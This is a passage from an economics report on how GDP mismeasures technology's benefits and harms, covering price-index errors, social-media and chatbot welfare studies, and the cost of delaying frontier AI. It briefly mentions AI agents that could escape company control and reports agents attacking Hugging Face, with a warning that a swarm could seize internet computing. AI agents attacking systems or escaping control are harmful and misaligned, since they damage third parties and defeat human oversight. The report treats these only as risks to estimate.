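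An experiment could separate the effect of better models from the effect of reorganisation. A large company could divide similar teams at random into four groups:

| | Existing work process | Redesigned work process |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | Group A | Group B |
| Newest model | Group C | Group D |

If group B does almost as well as group D, reorganisation is the main constraint, and the company would lose little from a short frontier delay. If group C does almost as well, the model is the constraint. If only group D improves, the company needs both the model and the reorganisation, and a delay to either one postpones the gain. The teams would need enough time to learn the new process, because redesign would look like a failure if the test ended during the first part of the J-curve.

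The two explanations can also be tested over time. The J-curve predicts that measured productivity growth will eventually overstate true growth, after hidden investment levels off. If companies finish retraining and reorganising and productivity still does not accelerate, a lag becomes a less convincing explanation. The remaining explanations would be that the statistics miss an unusually large amount of the benefits, or that the benefits were smaller than people expected.

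## How large measurement errors have been in the past

Economists have tried for decades to estimate how much growth US statistics miss. Most careful estimates fall between about 0.5 and 1 percentage point a year, and the error does not seem to have grown much when smartphones and free online services arrived. An analyst can start from this record and then ask whether AI is different.

### The Boskin Commission

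In 1995 the US Senate appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin of Stanford University, to study whether the consumer price index (CPI) overstated inflation. A lot of money depended on the answer, because the government raises Social Security pensions in line with the CPI. In the Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), they concluded that the index was rising 1.1 percentage points a year too fast, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. More than half of the error came from new products and better quality:

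| Source of error | Points a year | Does it still affect real GDP? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers switch between categories, such as from apples to bananas | 0.15 | Mostly not, because GDP uses up-to-date spending weights |
| Shoppers switch within a category, such as to the ice cream on sale | 0.25 | Mostly not, because of a new formula in 1999 |
| New products and better quality | 0.60 | Yes |
| New, cheaper shops | 0.10 | Yes |

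Moulton (2018), in *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity*, reviewed two decades of improvements to the statistics and estimated the remaining error in the consumer price index (CPI) at about 0.85 percentage point a year. Moulton, who used to work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, found no evidence that the overall error had worsened since 1996. The formula introduced in 1999 alone had cut measured inflation by about 0.2 percentage point.

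Errors from new products have been harder to fix. When smartphones arrived, shops kept selling basic phones, so if a basic phone disappeared from the CPI sample, the price collector probably replaced it with another basic phone. Smartphones probably entered the sample mainly when the Bureau of Labor Statistics renewed it, which the bureau does over a four-year cycle. During renewal, the bureau links the new items to the old ones without adjusting for quality.

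The CPI figure is too high for correcting GDP, because GDP mostly avoids the first two errors in the table. Money and Banking's *Inflation and Price Measurement* (2018) puts the error at roughly 0.5 percentage point a year for the price index of personal consumption expenditures, which covers the household spending in GDP.

### When new producers replace old ones

Price collectors often can't find the item they priced last time. Moulton reports that in the year to November 2014 they found the same item 73% of the time, while 22% of items were temporarily unavailable and 5% were permanently gone. If the collector finds a close substitute, the bureau uses the substitute's price. Otherwise it either estimates the difference in quality or imputes the price change by assuming that the missing item's price moved like the prices of similar items still on sale.

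Imputation can miss growth when a product disappears because a competitor made something better. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which 80% of products stay the same and rise in price by 4%. Existing makers improve another 10% of products, and rivals replace the last 10% with better ones. Quality-adjusted prices fall by 6% in both of these groups.

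True inflation: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × (−6%) = 2.0%

Inflation with imputation: 8/9 × 4% + 1/9 × (−6%) = 2.9%

The statistician leaves out the products that rivals replaced and assumes the rest are typical. If spending grows by 4%, true growth is 2% but measured growth is only 1.1%.

Nobody has data on every product in the economy, so the economists used employment at individual workplaces instead. If new restaurants are better than old ones, customers move to them and the old ones lose market share. The loss of share shows how much better the new ones are, once we know how readily customers switch:

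missing growth = ln(survivors' share in year 1 ÷ survivors' share in year 2) ÷ (σ − 1)

Survivors are businesses that operate in both years, and σ measures how readily customers switch when relative prices change. Suppose survivors employ 97% of restaurant workers in year 1, with the rest at restaurants about to close, and 96% in year 2, with the rest at new ones. If σ is 3, missing growth is about 0.5%. If customers switch more readily, a smaller improvement explains the same shift, so the estimate is lower.

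Measured productivity growth was 1.87% a year from 1983 to 2013, and Aghion and colleagues estimated that the statistics missed another 0.54 percentage points a year. The published version (2019) also puts the figure at about half a point.

The estimate is sensitive to some assumptions. Raising or lowering σ − 1 by a quarter gives a range of 0.43 to 0.72. The economists also gave new workplaces five years to grow before measuring their share, and without that wait the estimate drops to 0.23. More than 60% of the missing growth came from hotels, restaurants and shops, and almost none from manufacturing. This may partly reflect the spread of national chains. But if a growing town adds ten restaurants much like its old ones, the method counts them as a gain in variety, even if residents barely notice.

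The method may also miss some growth. Health care, construction and education add nothing to the total because, based on the available data, customers in these sectors appeared to treat all suppliers as perfect substitutes, which is implausible for hospitals.

### Why a constant error can't explain a slowdown

US labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year over the next eleven years. Some economists and technologists suspected that growth had not slowed and that the statistics were missing the benefits of smartphones, search engines and social networks.

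For this to be true, the statistics must have missed more growth after 2004 than before. Suppose they missed 0.6 point a year in the earlier period:

| Growth, % a year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 2.8 | 1.3 | −1.5 |
| True, if the error stays at 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.9 | −1.5 |
| True, if the error rises to 1.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| True, if the error rises to 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |

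A constant error makes growth look too low in both periods but leaves the slowdown unchanged. The error would have to more than triple to remove the slowdown. In a Kent Clark Center poll of economists on the question, Daron Acemoglu of MIT replied that productivity had always been mismeasured and that there was "no compelling evidence that this has gotten worse".

A constant error still matters for living standards. If the statistics understated growth by 0.6 percentage points every year, output after 20 years would be about 13% higher than they show.

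The same reasoning applies to a decision about slowing AI. An analyst might forecast measured growth of 3% a year with frontier progress and 2.5% without it. If the statistics miss 0.6 percentage points of growth in both cases, frontier progress still adds half a point. She should adjust that half point only for unmeasured benefits that come from frontier AI. If she added the whole historical error to the cost of a slowdown, she would include gains that don't depend on frontier AI, such as better restaurants.

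### Two tests of the slowdown after 2004

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) corrected US productivity figures for errors they could estimate. They used better price indexes for computers, communications equipment and software, counted more kinds of intangible investment, and made rough allowances for internet access, online shopping, global trade and fracking.

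Correcting for measurement errors raised estimated labour productivity growth after 2004, but raised it even more for 1995–2004, so the estimated slowdown became slightly larger. The statistics had become worse at tracking some computer prices, but the United States was making far fewer computers by then, so each error had less effect on GDP.

The slowdown was also too widespread to blame on a few digital products. About two-thirds of industries slowed, including manufacturing and the wholesale and retail trades, where measurement is relatively good. The economy's shift towards services, whose output is harder to measure, explained almost none of the slowdown.

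Byrne and colleagues accepted that people benefit from Google and Facebook. They treated most of the benefit as household production, which productivity figures leave out, and thought it too small to offset what people lost from slower market growth.

*Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2017) estimated that annual US output would have been at least $3 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its rate before the slowdown. A 2016 working version gave a slightly lower figure of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 for every American. To explain the whole slowdown, unmeasured benefits would have to have grown by the full amount of this gap since 2004, so benefits that people already had in 2004 don't count.

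One test checked whether productivity slowed more in countries that used or made more digital products, as it should have if those products were causing the error. Productivity growth fell in 29 of 30 countries, all but Spain, and the average dropped from 2.58% to 1.38% a year. The size of the fall had no clear relationship with the share of households with broadband or the share of the economy devoted to information technology. The broadband comparison covered only 25 countries, so it can't exclude a modest link. By a rough calculation from the published margin of error, typically high broadband use could have made a country's slowdown about 0.3 percentage points larger than average, which would still leave most of the slowdown unexplained.

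Another test added up what people gain from the internet. Most estimates came to less than $135 billion a year. The largest, which values the time people spend online, implied a gain of $842 billion since 2004, less than a third of the missing output. But this method assumes the internet was worth about $3,850 a year to each person with broadband in both 2004 and 2015, so it counts the spread of broadband but not any improvement in what people do with it. If the value per person had doubled, the gain would be about $1.8 trillion, still only two-thirds of the missing output.

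The working version also covers the industries that make digital products, including electronics, software, media and telecommunications. Their measured real output grew by 64% between 2004 and 2015. For these industries to account for the missing $2.7 trillion, their real output would have had to grow almost fivefold and their prices to fall by about 65% instead of 15%.

The last test compared total income with total output, which should be equal in principle. If companies pay programmers to make products and then give those products away, the wages might appear in income while the products are missing from output. After 2004, measured income exceeded measured output by an average of 0.4% of GDP. But the gap first appeared in 1998, when productivity was booming, and it came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

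Syverson did not consider any of these tests decisive alone, but together they make it very unlikely that mismeasurement explains most of the slowdown. The work on vanished products, which covers the whole private economy outside farming, supports the same conclusion. Aghion and colleagues found that annual missing growth rose by 0.17 percentage points between 1996–2005 and 2006–2013, while measured annual growth fell by 1.7 points.

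### Feldstein's case for a larger error

The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein thought economists were too confident about the size of the error. In *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income and Productivity* (2017), he called the official figures "at best a lower bound on the true real growth rate".

Feldstein's main complaint was about how statisticians measure quality. When they have no regression to estimate the value of a product's features, they often ask the maker how much an improvement added to production costs. If a company makes a better product for the same cost, this method records no improvement. He thought this was backwards, since many of the best improvements come from new ideas and need not cost more.

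Services are an even larger problem. Health care makes up more than 15% of US GDP, and the official figures focus on the cost of treatment and barely reflect whether patients get better. They imply that productivity in health care fell every year from 1987 to 2001, a period in which treatments such as cataract surgery improved greatly. If AI helps doctors make better diagnoses at the same cost, GDP could miss most of the benefit.

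Feldstein agreed that free online services could not explain the recent slowdown, so his view is compatible with the two tests. Statistics can miss a lot of growth in every period without the error getting much worse. But he offered no estimate of the total, and "lower bound" is too strong, because some errors make growth look too high. For example, when American manufacturers switched to cheaper foreign suppliers, the import price index missed the savings. Moulton cites an estimate that this overstated growth in manufacturing output by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2007. After quality adjustment succeeded with computers, adjustments for other consumer goods had small effects, and some raised measured inflation.

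### Whether AI breaks the pattern

Korinek and McKelvey accept that past errors were too small to explain the slowdown, but they argue that AI could be different. Better chips and free websites helped people work or enjoy their leisure, so the gains were limited by what people could do with them. AI may instead replace human labour. Buyers would then compare its price with a worker's wage rather than with the price of last year's AI, and rapid growth in AI capacity could raise the output of the whole economy.

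A household that used to pay a lawyer $400 for a will might now get an equally good one from an AI service for $40. If statisticians treat the AI service as a separate product, they add it to the price index at $40 and record no fall in price. Real spending on wills then appears to drop by 90%, although the household has the same will. The Boskin Commission found the same error with new, cheaper shops and estimated it at only 0.1 percentage point a year. If 1% of household spending switched to AI in this way every year, the index would overstate annual inflation by 0.9 percentage point. The error would be smaller if the AI's wills were worse, since part of the price difference would then reflect quality.

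But replacing workers with AI does not always cause a measurement error. If an insurer replaces claims staff with AI and cuts the premium on an unchanged policy, an ordinary price index records the cut. The statistics are more likely to miss the gain when AI changes what customers buy or whom they buy it from.

AI is also still a small part of the economy. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of $164 billion for AI services in 2025 is about 0.5% of US GDP. Aghion and colleagues found that missing growth in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, doubled after 2005 to 1.9 points a year, but the sector employed so few people that this added only 0.04 point to the national total. AI may not stay small for long, though, since two more years of growth at the 2025 rate would take AI services to almost $1 trillion, or around 3% of GDP.

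Even if AI replaces many workers, things like laboratory tests, building sites and the time regulators need will still limit the gains. If AI took over a tenth of all work at almost no cost over ten years, and the people it replaced found equally productive jobs, output would be about 11% higher, adding roughly one percentage point a year to growth. If the statistics missed half of that, the error in measured annual growth would rise by half a point, to about double its usual size. Faster replacement would make the error larger, while a shortage of new jobs would reduce the output gain.

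### A range for the error

Official figures plausibly understate US real GDP growth by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, with a central estimate of about 0.5.

The low end uses only the 0.5-point error in consumer prices. Household consumption is a little over two-thirds of GDP, so this error lowers measured GDP growth by about 0.3 point. The high end adds the growth missed when new producers replace old ones. The largest estimate across the different values of σ is 0.72 point for private businesses outside farming. These businesses produce about 74% of GDP, so that is about 0.5 point for the whole economy. Before rounding, the two errors add up to nearly 0.9 point.

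The range depends on several assumptions:

- At the low end, errors in the prices of investment goods, government services and trade cancel out.
- At the high end, the two estimates do not overlap. They probably do, since both include some new products, which is why the central estimate is well below 0.9.
- The analyst counts the consumer surplus from free services, and any unrecorded harms, separately.
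- Health care and other services are not much worse measured than these studies suggest. If Feldstein was right about them, the error could be above 0.9 point, and some economists have argued for 2 points or more.
- AI does not yet replace labour on a large scale. For a forecast in which it does, the analyst should estimate the missed price falls directly, as in the example of the will, because the historical range would no longer be a good guide.

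## Counting harms that the accounts leave out

Adding half a percentage point a year to measured growth corrects for missing benefits but not for missing harms. Harms are harder to add up because nobody buys or sells them, and the people who suffer them often don't use the product.

### Four kinds of uncounted harm

| Kind of harm | Example | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Unpriced damage to other people | A scammer with a chatbot frightens a pensioner, who sleeps badly for months | None |
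| Defensive spending | A family starts paying $10 a month for fraud protection | Adds $10 a month of consumption |
| Losses users do not foresee | A student lets a chatbot do his algebra and learns less of it | None now, perhaps lower output in ten years |
| Latent risk | A company runs AI agents that could escape its control but so far have not | None until something goes wrong |

GDP already includes some damage to other people. *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) gives the example of a power station whose pollution harms a berry farm. The farm sells fewer berries, so total output falls by the right amount, although the loss is recorded under farming rather than electricity. If the pollution gives people asthma or spoils a view, the accounts leave out that harm. A cyberattack that closes a factory for a week also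 lowers GDP, so an analyst who subtracted the lost output again would count it twice. GDP does not include harms such as a pensioner's poor sleep.

Defensive spending can raise GDP or leave it unchanged. If ten million families each start paying $120 a year for fraud protection, consumption of fraud protection rises by $1.2 billion. If they pay for it by eating out less, total consumption stays the same, but they have given up $1.2 billion of meals just to be as safe as they were before. A company's spending on security consultants counts as an intermediate input, while its spending on security software that will last for years counts as investment, which adds to GDP.

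Latent risk is the hardest harm to see. A 1% yearly chance of $100 billion in damage costs $1 billion a year on average, but in a typical year none of that cost appears in the accounts.

### Subtracting pollution from output

Muller and his co-authors worked out how to subtract unpriced damage from an industry's output. They started with a government inventory of six air pollutants from about 10,000 sources across the United States in 2002. A computer model estimated how the pollution spread, how many people, crops and buildings it reached, and how much damage it did. They then added one ton of one pollutant at one source, ran the model again, and took the increase in national damage as the price of that ton. They repeated this for every pollutant and source, about 60,000 times, and multiplied each price by the amount emitted.

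Most of the damage was early death. To put a price on it, the economists used the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is inferred from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death. They used a VSL of $6 million, which is the value if 100,000 people would each pay $60 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. The economists gave less weight to the deaths of older people, who had fewer years left to live.

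Total damage came to $184 billion a year. The economists compared each industry's share with its value added, meaning the value of its output minus the goods and services it buys from other businesses. In seven industries the damage was clearly larger:

| Industry | Damage ÷ value added, VSL of $6 million | With a VSL of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Solid waste burning | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Oil-fired power | 5.1 | 1.8 |
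| Sewage treatment | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Coal-fired power | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Stone quarrying | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Marinas | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Other petroleum and coal products | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Coal-fired power caused $53 billion of damage, more than any other industry, but its value added was only about $24 billion, so its adjusted value added was about −$29 billion. With the lower value of a statistical life, coal's adjusted value added becomes positive, and only three of the seven negative industries stay negative. If every death counts equally regardless of age, coal's ratio of damage to value added rises from about 2.2 to 5.6. The ranking of industries hardly changed under these assumptions, so the method is better at identifying the sources of damage than at measuring its size.

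A negative figure does not mean that an industry should close. The American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the paper explains that these industries pollute more than they would if they had to pay for the damage. Coal plants that had to pay would cut emissions, raise prices and sell less electricity. Sewage plants are also worth more than the fees they charge, so their value added was too low even before pollution damage was subtracted.

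Leaving out unpriced harm can bias measured growth in either direction. In *Longrun Environmental Accounting in the US Economy*, Muller found that air pollution damage fell from roughly 30% of US output after the Second World War to under 10% in 2016. GDP grew faster than output net of pollution damage before the Clean Air Act of 1970 and more slowly afterwards. If the share was still 30% in 1970 and had dropped to 10% by 2016, GDP understated growth by about half a percentage point a year, which is as large as the central estimate for all the growth that official figures miss.

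Analysts could already apply this method to the electricity AI uses. Muller and colleagues put the damage from coal power at 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour and from gas at 0.1 cents, excluding climate change. At those rates, a data centre using a billion kilowatt-hours a year would cause $28 million of damage if it ran on coal and about $1 million on gas. Power stations have changed since 2002, so these figures only illustrate the calculation.

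Most other AI harms have no equivalent of an emissions inventory. For example, nobody has counted how many pensioners each chatbot has frightened in each county, or put a price on that harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible harms to third parties, including lost jobs, misinformation, discrimination, leaks of personal data and cyberattacks, and explains why each is hard to measure.

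### Why surplus surveys can overstate welfare

Besides effects on other people, the chatbot surveys leave out "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Social media experiments suggest that such omissions can matter a great deal.

Sometimes people value a product mainly because everyone else has it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a trap when many people use a product they would prefer did not exist. In an experiment, they asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They would later pick an offer at random and make it only to students who had said they would accept that much, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

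The students also considered what would happen if other people left. According to the 2023 working version, the economists promised a mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. The economists' policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the average results:

| Value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user leaves | $55 | $47 |
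| The user leaves and others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone taking part leaves, counting the views of non-users too | −$43 | −$9 |

The average TikTok user would have to be paid $55 to quit while everyone else on campus kept using it, but would pay $24 to have the whole campus quit, themselves included. This implies that being the only person without TikTok is $79 worse than living on a campus where nobody has it. A standard survey measures only the first amount, so it records a $55 benefit from a product whose existence makes the average user $24 worse off.

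When the economists repeated the exercise with map apps, the value of having them stayed large and positive even when everyone would lose them. This suggests that the social media results don't simply reflect a dislike of technology companies or other people's screen habits. But students are unusually heavy users of social media, and the size of the effects probably differs in other groups, according to the brief. Students in the Instagram experiment gave the mass deactivation about a 45% chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less.

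People can also misjudge what a product does for them. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was $100. The economists randomly split those who would accept less than $102 into a group paid to deactivate and a control group.

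Deactivating Facebook freed up about an hour a day. People spent more time with family and friends and also watched more television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using the Facebook app about 22% less than the control group.

After four weeks without Facebook, the people who had deactivated also wanted up to 14% less money to do it again. Some of their original valuation therefore seems to have come from habit or from a poor guess about life without Facebook. But most of it remained, so the experiment is a reason to reduce surplus estimates rather than discard them.

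A much larger follow-up found smaller effects on mood. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025) reports that emotional well-being improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. These gains are about 15% to 22% of the benefit of established psychological treatments.

### Evidence on chatbots

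No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked chatbot users what they would accept if everybody gave up AI together. Two experiments test parts of the idea.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used AI for practical tasks rather than for company.

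Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. They also saw more people in person. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant change in overall emotional state or in time spent working. People may have got less done in the same hours, so the finding on working time does not show that AI was useless at work.

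The experiment provides little evidence about the money value of AI. It admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who value it most, and its main outcomes did not include a second valuation afterwards. The dropout rate was also higher in the control group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), though correcting for this gave similar results. People who gave up AI for two weeks reported using it less afterwards, but the difference was not significant among those who shared their ChatGPT records.

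Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues came closer to testing for a trap in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025). They asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average amount parents would pay was about $11 higher at 80% than at 20%, an increase of more than 60%.

Some parents also read that high-school students who had used a chatbot all semester later did nearly 20% worse on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's skills, and 57% said they would prefer a world where no students could use AI, compared with 44% of other parents. But they were willing to pay just as much for the subscription. In *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI*, Chicago Booth's summary of the study, the researchers suggest that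 companies may overinvest in AI for a similar reason, to avoid falling behind competitors.

The parents paid nothing to say they preferred a ban, so their answers are weaker evidence than the students' valuations of TikTok. The study also covers education, where a child's rank matters. If similar pressure accounted for three-eighths of the amount all chatbot users say they would have to be paid to quit, the published surplus of $172 billion would drop to about $108 billion, but nobody knows the true share.

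That share probably depends on the task. The tenant who needs help with a letter benefits whether or not her neighbours use chatbots. If her landlord uses one to write a longer and more intimidating reply, she needs the chatbot partly to respond to him. Neither would agree to give it up alone, even though they might both be better off if neither had it.

The evidence on lost skills is mixed. In a field experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, maths scores were 17% lower after unrestricted access to a chatbot ended. A version that guided students instead of giving answers did little or no lasting damage. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI raised undergraduates' scores on a new topic by 0.25 standard deviations. The gain was still there a week later, but a week is too short to show whether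 someone stops practising a skill. The design of the tool and the way students use it may explain the difference between the studies.

### The harms recorded in 2026

Some harms from AI in 2026 were recorded much better than others, and software flaws are the easiest to count. More than 100,000 had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but if that share holds, the number they exploit doubles with the total.

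The number of flaws AI finds does not measure damage, because most of them already existed and finding one is useful if someone fixes it before criminals discover it. Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers. GDP includes the work of paid engineers who install the fixes, but it leaves out the unpaid work of volunteers who write many of them and the extra risk everyone bears while a known flaw stays open.

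OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, causing almost no recorded damage. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic cost was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no probability, and he runs a company that competes with OpenAI. If the chance were 1% a year and the damage $300 billion, the expected cost would be $3 billion a year. At 10%, it would be $30 billion. The incident is good evidence that the risk is real, but one near miss isn't enough to tell whether the chance is closer to 1% or 10%.

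Researchers have studied the harms of AI companions mostly through surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a study of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people design and talk to chatbot characters. Some who confided in chatbots about personal problems felt worse. Lonely people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so this is weak evidence that confiding made them feel worse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that heavier use went with less in-person contact and lower well-being, including among the 331 people who were still using chatbots at the second survey.

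An experiment with French adults gives stronger evidence. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a randomly chosen group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. This group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the control group. The study tracked more than 12,000 people, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026). But the group talked to AI because they were asked to, and people who choose to do so may benefit more. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) reached the opposite conclusion to the French experiment.

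Official statistics cover jobs far better than loneliness, but economists still disagree about AI's effect on young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount has not clearly fallen. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring in Canada also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

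Even if AI caused a job loss, an analyst should not subtract all the lost wages. Suppose a company replaces a trainee who earns $50,000 with AI that costs $10,000. The trainee loses $50,000, and the company or its customers gain $40,000. If the trainee finds an equally good job next month, society loses little. If he spends two years unemployed, GDP reflects the work he doesn't do but not his distress. The training he misses may also lower output for decades, long after anyone would connect the loss to AI.

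### Are more benefits or more harms missing?

People who think GDP mainly misses benefits can point to a free product with more than 100 million American users, many of whom say they would need real compensation to give it up. The measured harms of ordinary use look small. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely but did not detectably change how they felt overall. GDP already reflects some of the most expensive harms, such as factory closures and lost work.

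The opposite case is that surveys of chatbot users leave out harm to other people, such as those who were defrauded by a chatbot, priced out of a job by one, or left out because their friends had one. Users also can't report a loss they haven't noticed. Economists have run three waves of a survey on what chatbots are worth to their users but no comparable survey of what everyone would pay to be free of the side effects, so the lack of a total for harms is partly due to a lack of research.

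An analyst can compare the missing harms with the missing benefits by estimating how large the harms would have to be to cancel the benefits. Spread over the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64, the published surplus of $172 billion is about $70 a month per person. Uncounted harms could be that large, but the claim would need strong evidence. If the analyst uses the median valuation instead of the mean, the surplus falls to about $6.50 a month per person. A little more spam, some worry about privacy and a slightly higher risk of fraud could plausibly cost people that much.

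Missing benefits probably exceed missing harms for everyday use of today's chatbots, because frequent users value the chatbots highly and the measured harms are mild. This judgment is much less secure for AI companions and for uses where people are trying to outdo each other. It does not cover latent risk, which could be larger than all the other items combined or close to zero.

### Harms that a slowdown would avoid

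Existing models keep causing harm during a slowdown. Scammers can keep using the chatbots they have, lonely people can keep confiding in them, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. An analyst should credit a slowdown with preventing only the harms that better models would have added during the delay, just as she counts only the benefits those models would have added as losses.

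That difference is large for some harms. Agents that can attack a small company today might be able to attack a national network after another year of progress, so delaying the more capable model postpones most of the danger. The difference may be small for companion apps, because existing models already hold convincing conversations. A rule about how those apps treat teenagers would probably help their users more than a limit on frontier training would.

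Software flaws are an intermediate case. Suppose AI finds 500 serious flaws a month in a group of programs, and maintainers can fix 300. The backlog grows by 2,400 in a year even if frontier progress is paused. If better models would have raised discoveries to 800 a month, the backlog would have grown by 6,000, so the pause avoids 3,600 open flaws. But if those models could also have written reliable fixes, raising repairs to 900 a month, the backlog would have shrunk by 1,200, so the pause leaves 3,600 more flaws open.

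Better models can reduce other harms too. The tenant who lost a day in court because her chatbot misread the law might have won with a more accurate one. If a policy moves computing power from research to serving customers, people will use existing models more, so they will get both more help and more mistakes.

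## Estimating the cost of a delay

After correcting the figures for benefits and harms, an analyst can estimate what a delay would cost. Suppose US output is $30 trillion a year and frontier progress would add another $150 billion (0.5%) each year. Compared with using only today's models, output would be $150 billion higher in year 1, $300 billion in year 2, and $1.5 trillion in year 10. If a slowdown delays these gains by a year, people are $150 billion a year worse off for as long as progress stays a year behind.

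If the gap lasts ten years and the discount rate is 3%, the present value of the loss is:

$150 billion × (1 − 1/1.03^10) ÷ 0.03 = $1.28 trillion

That is about 4% of one year's output, or $3,700 per American. A three-month delay would cost a quarter as much, $0.32 trillion.

Output does not include the value of longer lives. Suppose each year of frontier progress also leads to medical advances that save another 10,000 lives a year. A one-year delay then means 10,000 more deaths in every year of the gap. If the analyst values each life at $10 million, this adds $100 billion a year, or $0.85 trillion over the ten years. The full cost is $2.13 trillion, and dividing it by the cost in lost output gives a correction factor of 1.7.

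### Changing the assumptions

| Present value, $ trillions | Output | Missed by output | Total | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1.28 | 0.85 | 2.13 | 1.7 |
| Frontier progress adds 0.1% of output a year | 0.26 | 0.85 | 1.11 | 4.3 |
| Frontier progress adds 2% a year | 5.12 | 0.85 | 5.97 | 1.2 |
| Delay of a quarter of a year | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| Delay of two years | 2.41 | 1.61 | 4.02 | 1.7 |
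| Progress catches up after four years | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 1.7 |
| Progress never catches up | 5.00 | 3.33 | 8.33 | 1.7 |
| Add $40 billion a year of consumer surplus | 1.28 | 1.19 | 2.47 | 1.9 |
| Add that surplus and $60 billion a year of uncounted harms | 1.28 | 0.68 | 1.96 | 1.5 |

The $40 billion of consumer surplus is a rough figure based on the chatbot surveys. Their estimate of what better models were worth to users, scaled up to a full year of progress, is about $55 billion a year. The table uses $40 billion because that estimate is probably too high and partly overlaps with output. The $60 billion of harms is purely illustrative, since nobody has a total for them.

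The correction factor can rise even as the total cost falls. It is largest, at 4.3, when frontier progress adds only 0.1% to output, although the total cost is then about half that of the starting example. The factor is high because the value of the same 10,000 lives is large compared with such a small gain in output. An analyst should therefore report the cost in dollars as well as the factor.

The cost of a delay depends as much on how long progress stays behind as on how long the slowdown lasts. A one-year delay costs $0.93 trillion if progress catches up after four years and $8.33 trillion if it never does.

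### How much growth is at stake

The cost of a delay also depends heavily on the growth assumption, and forecasts of AI's contribution differ more than a hundredfold. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add about 0.1 percentage point a year, with the research group Epoch AI, which has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year under certain conditions. *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) gives the range of Acemoglu's estimate as 0.10 to 0.16 point a year over a decade. That estimate dates from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest, because models have become much more capable since then.

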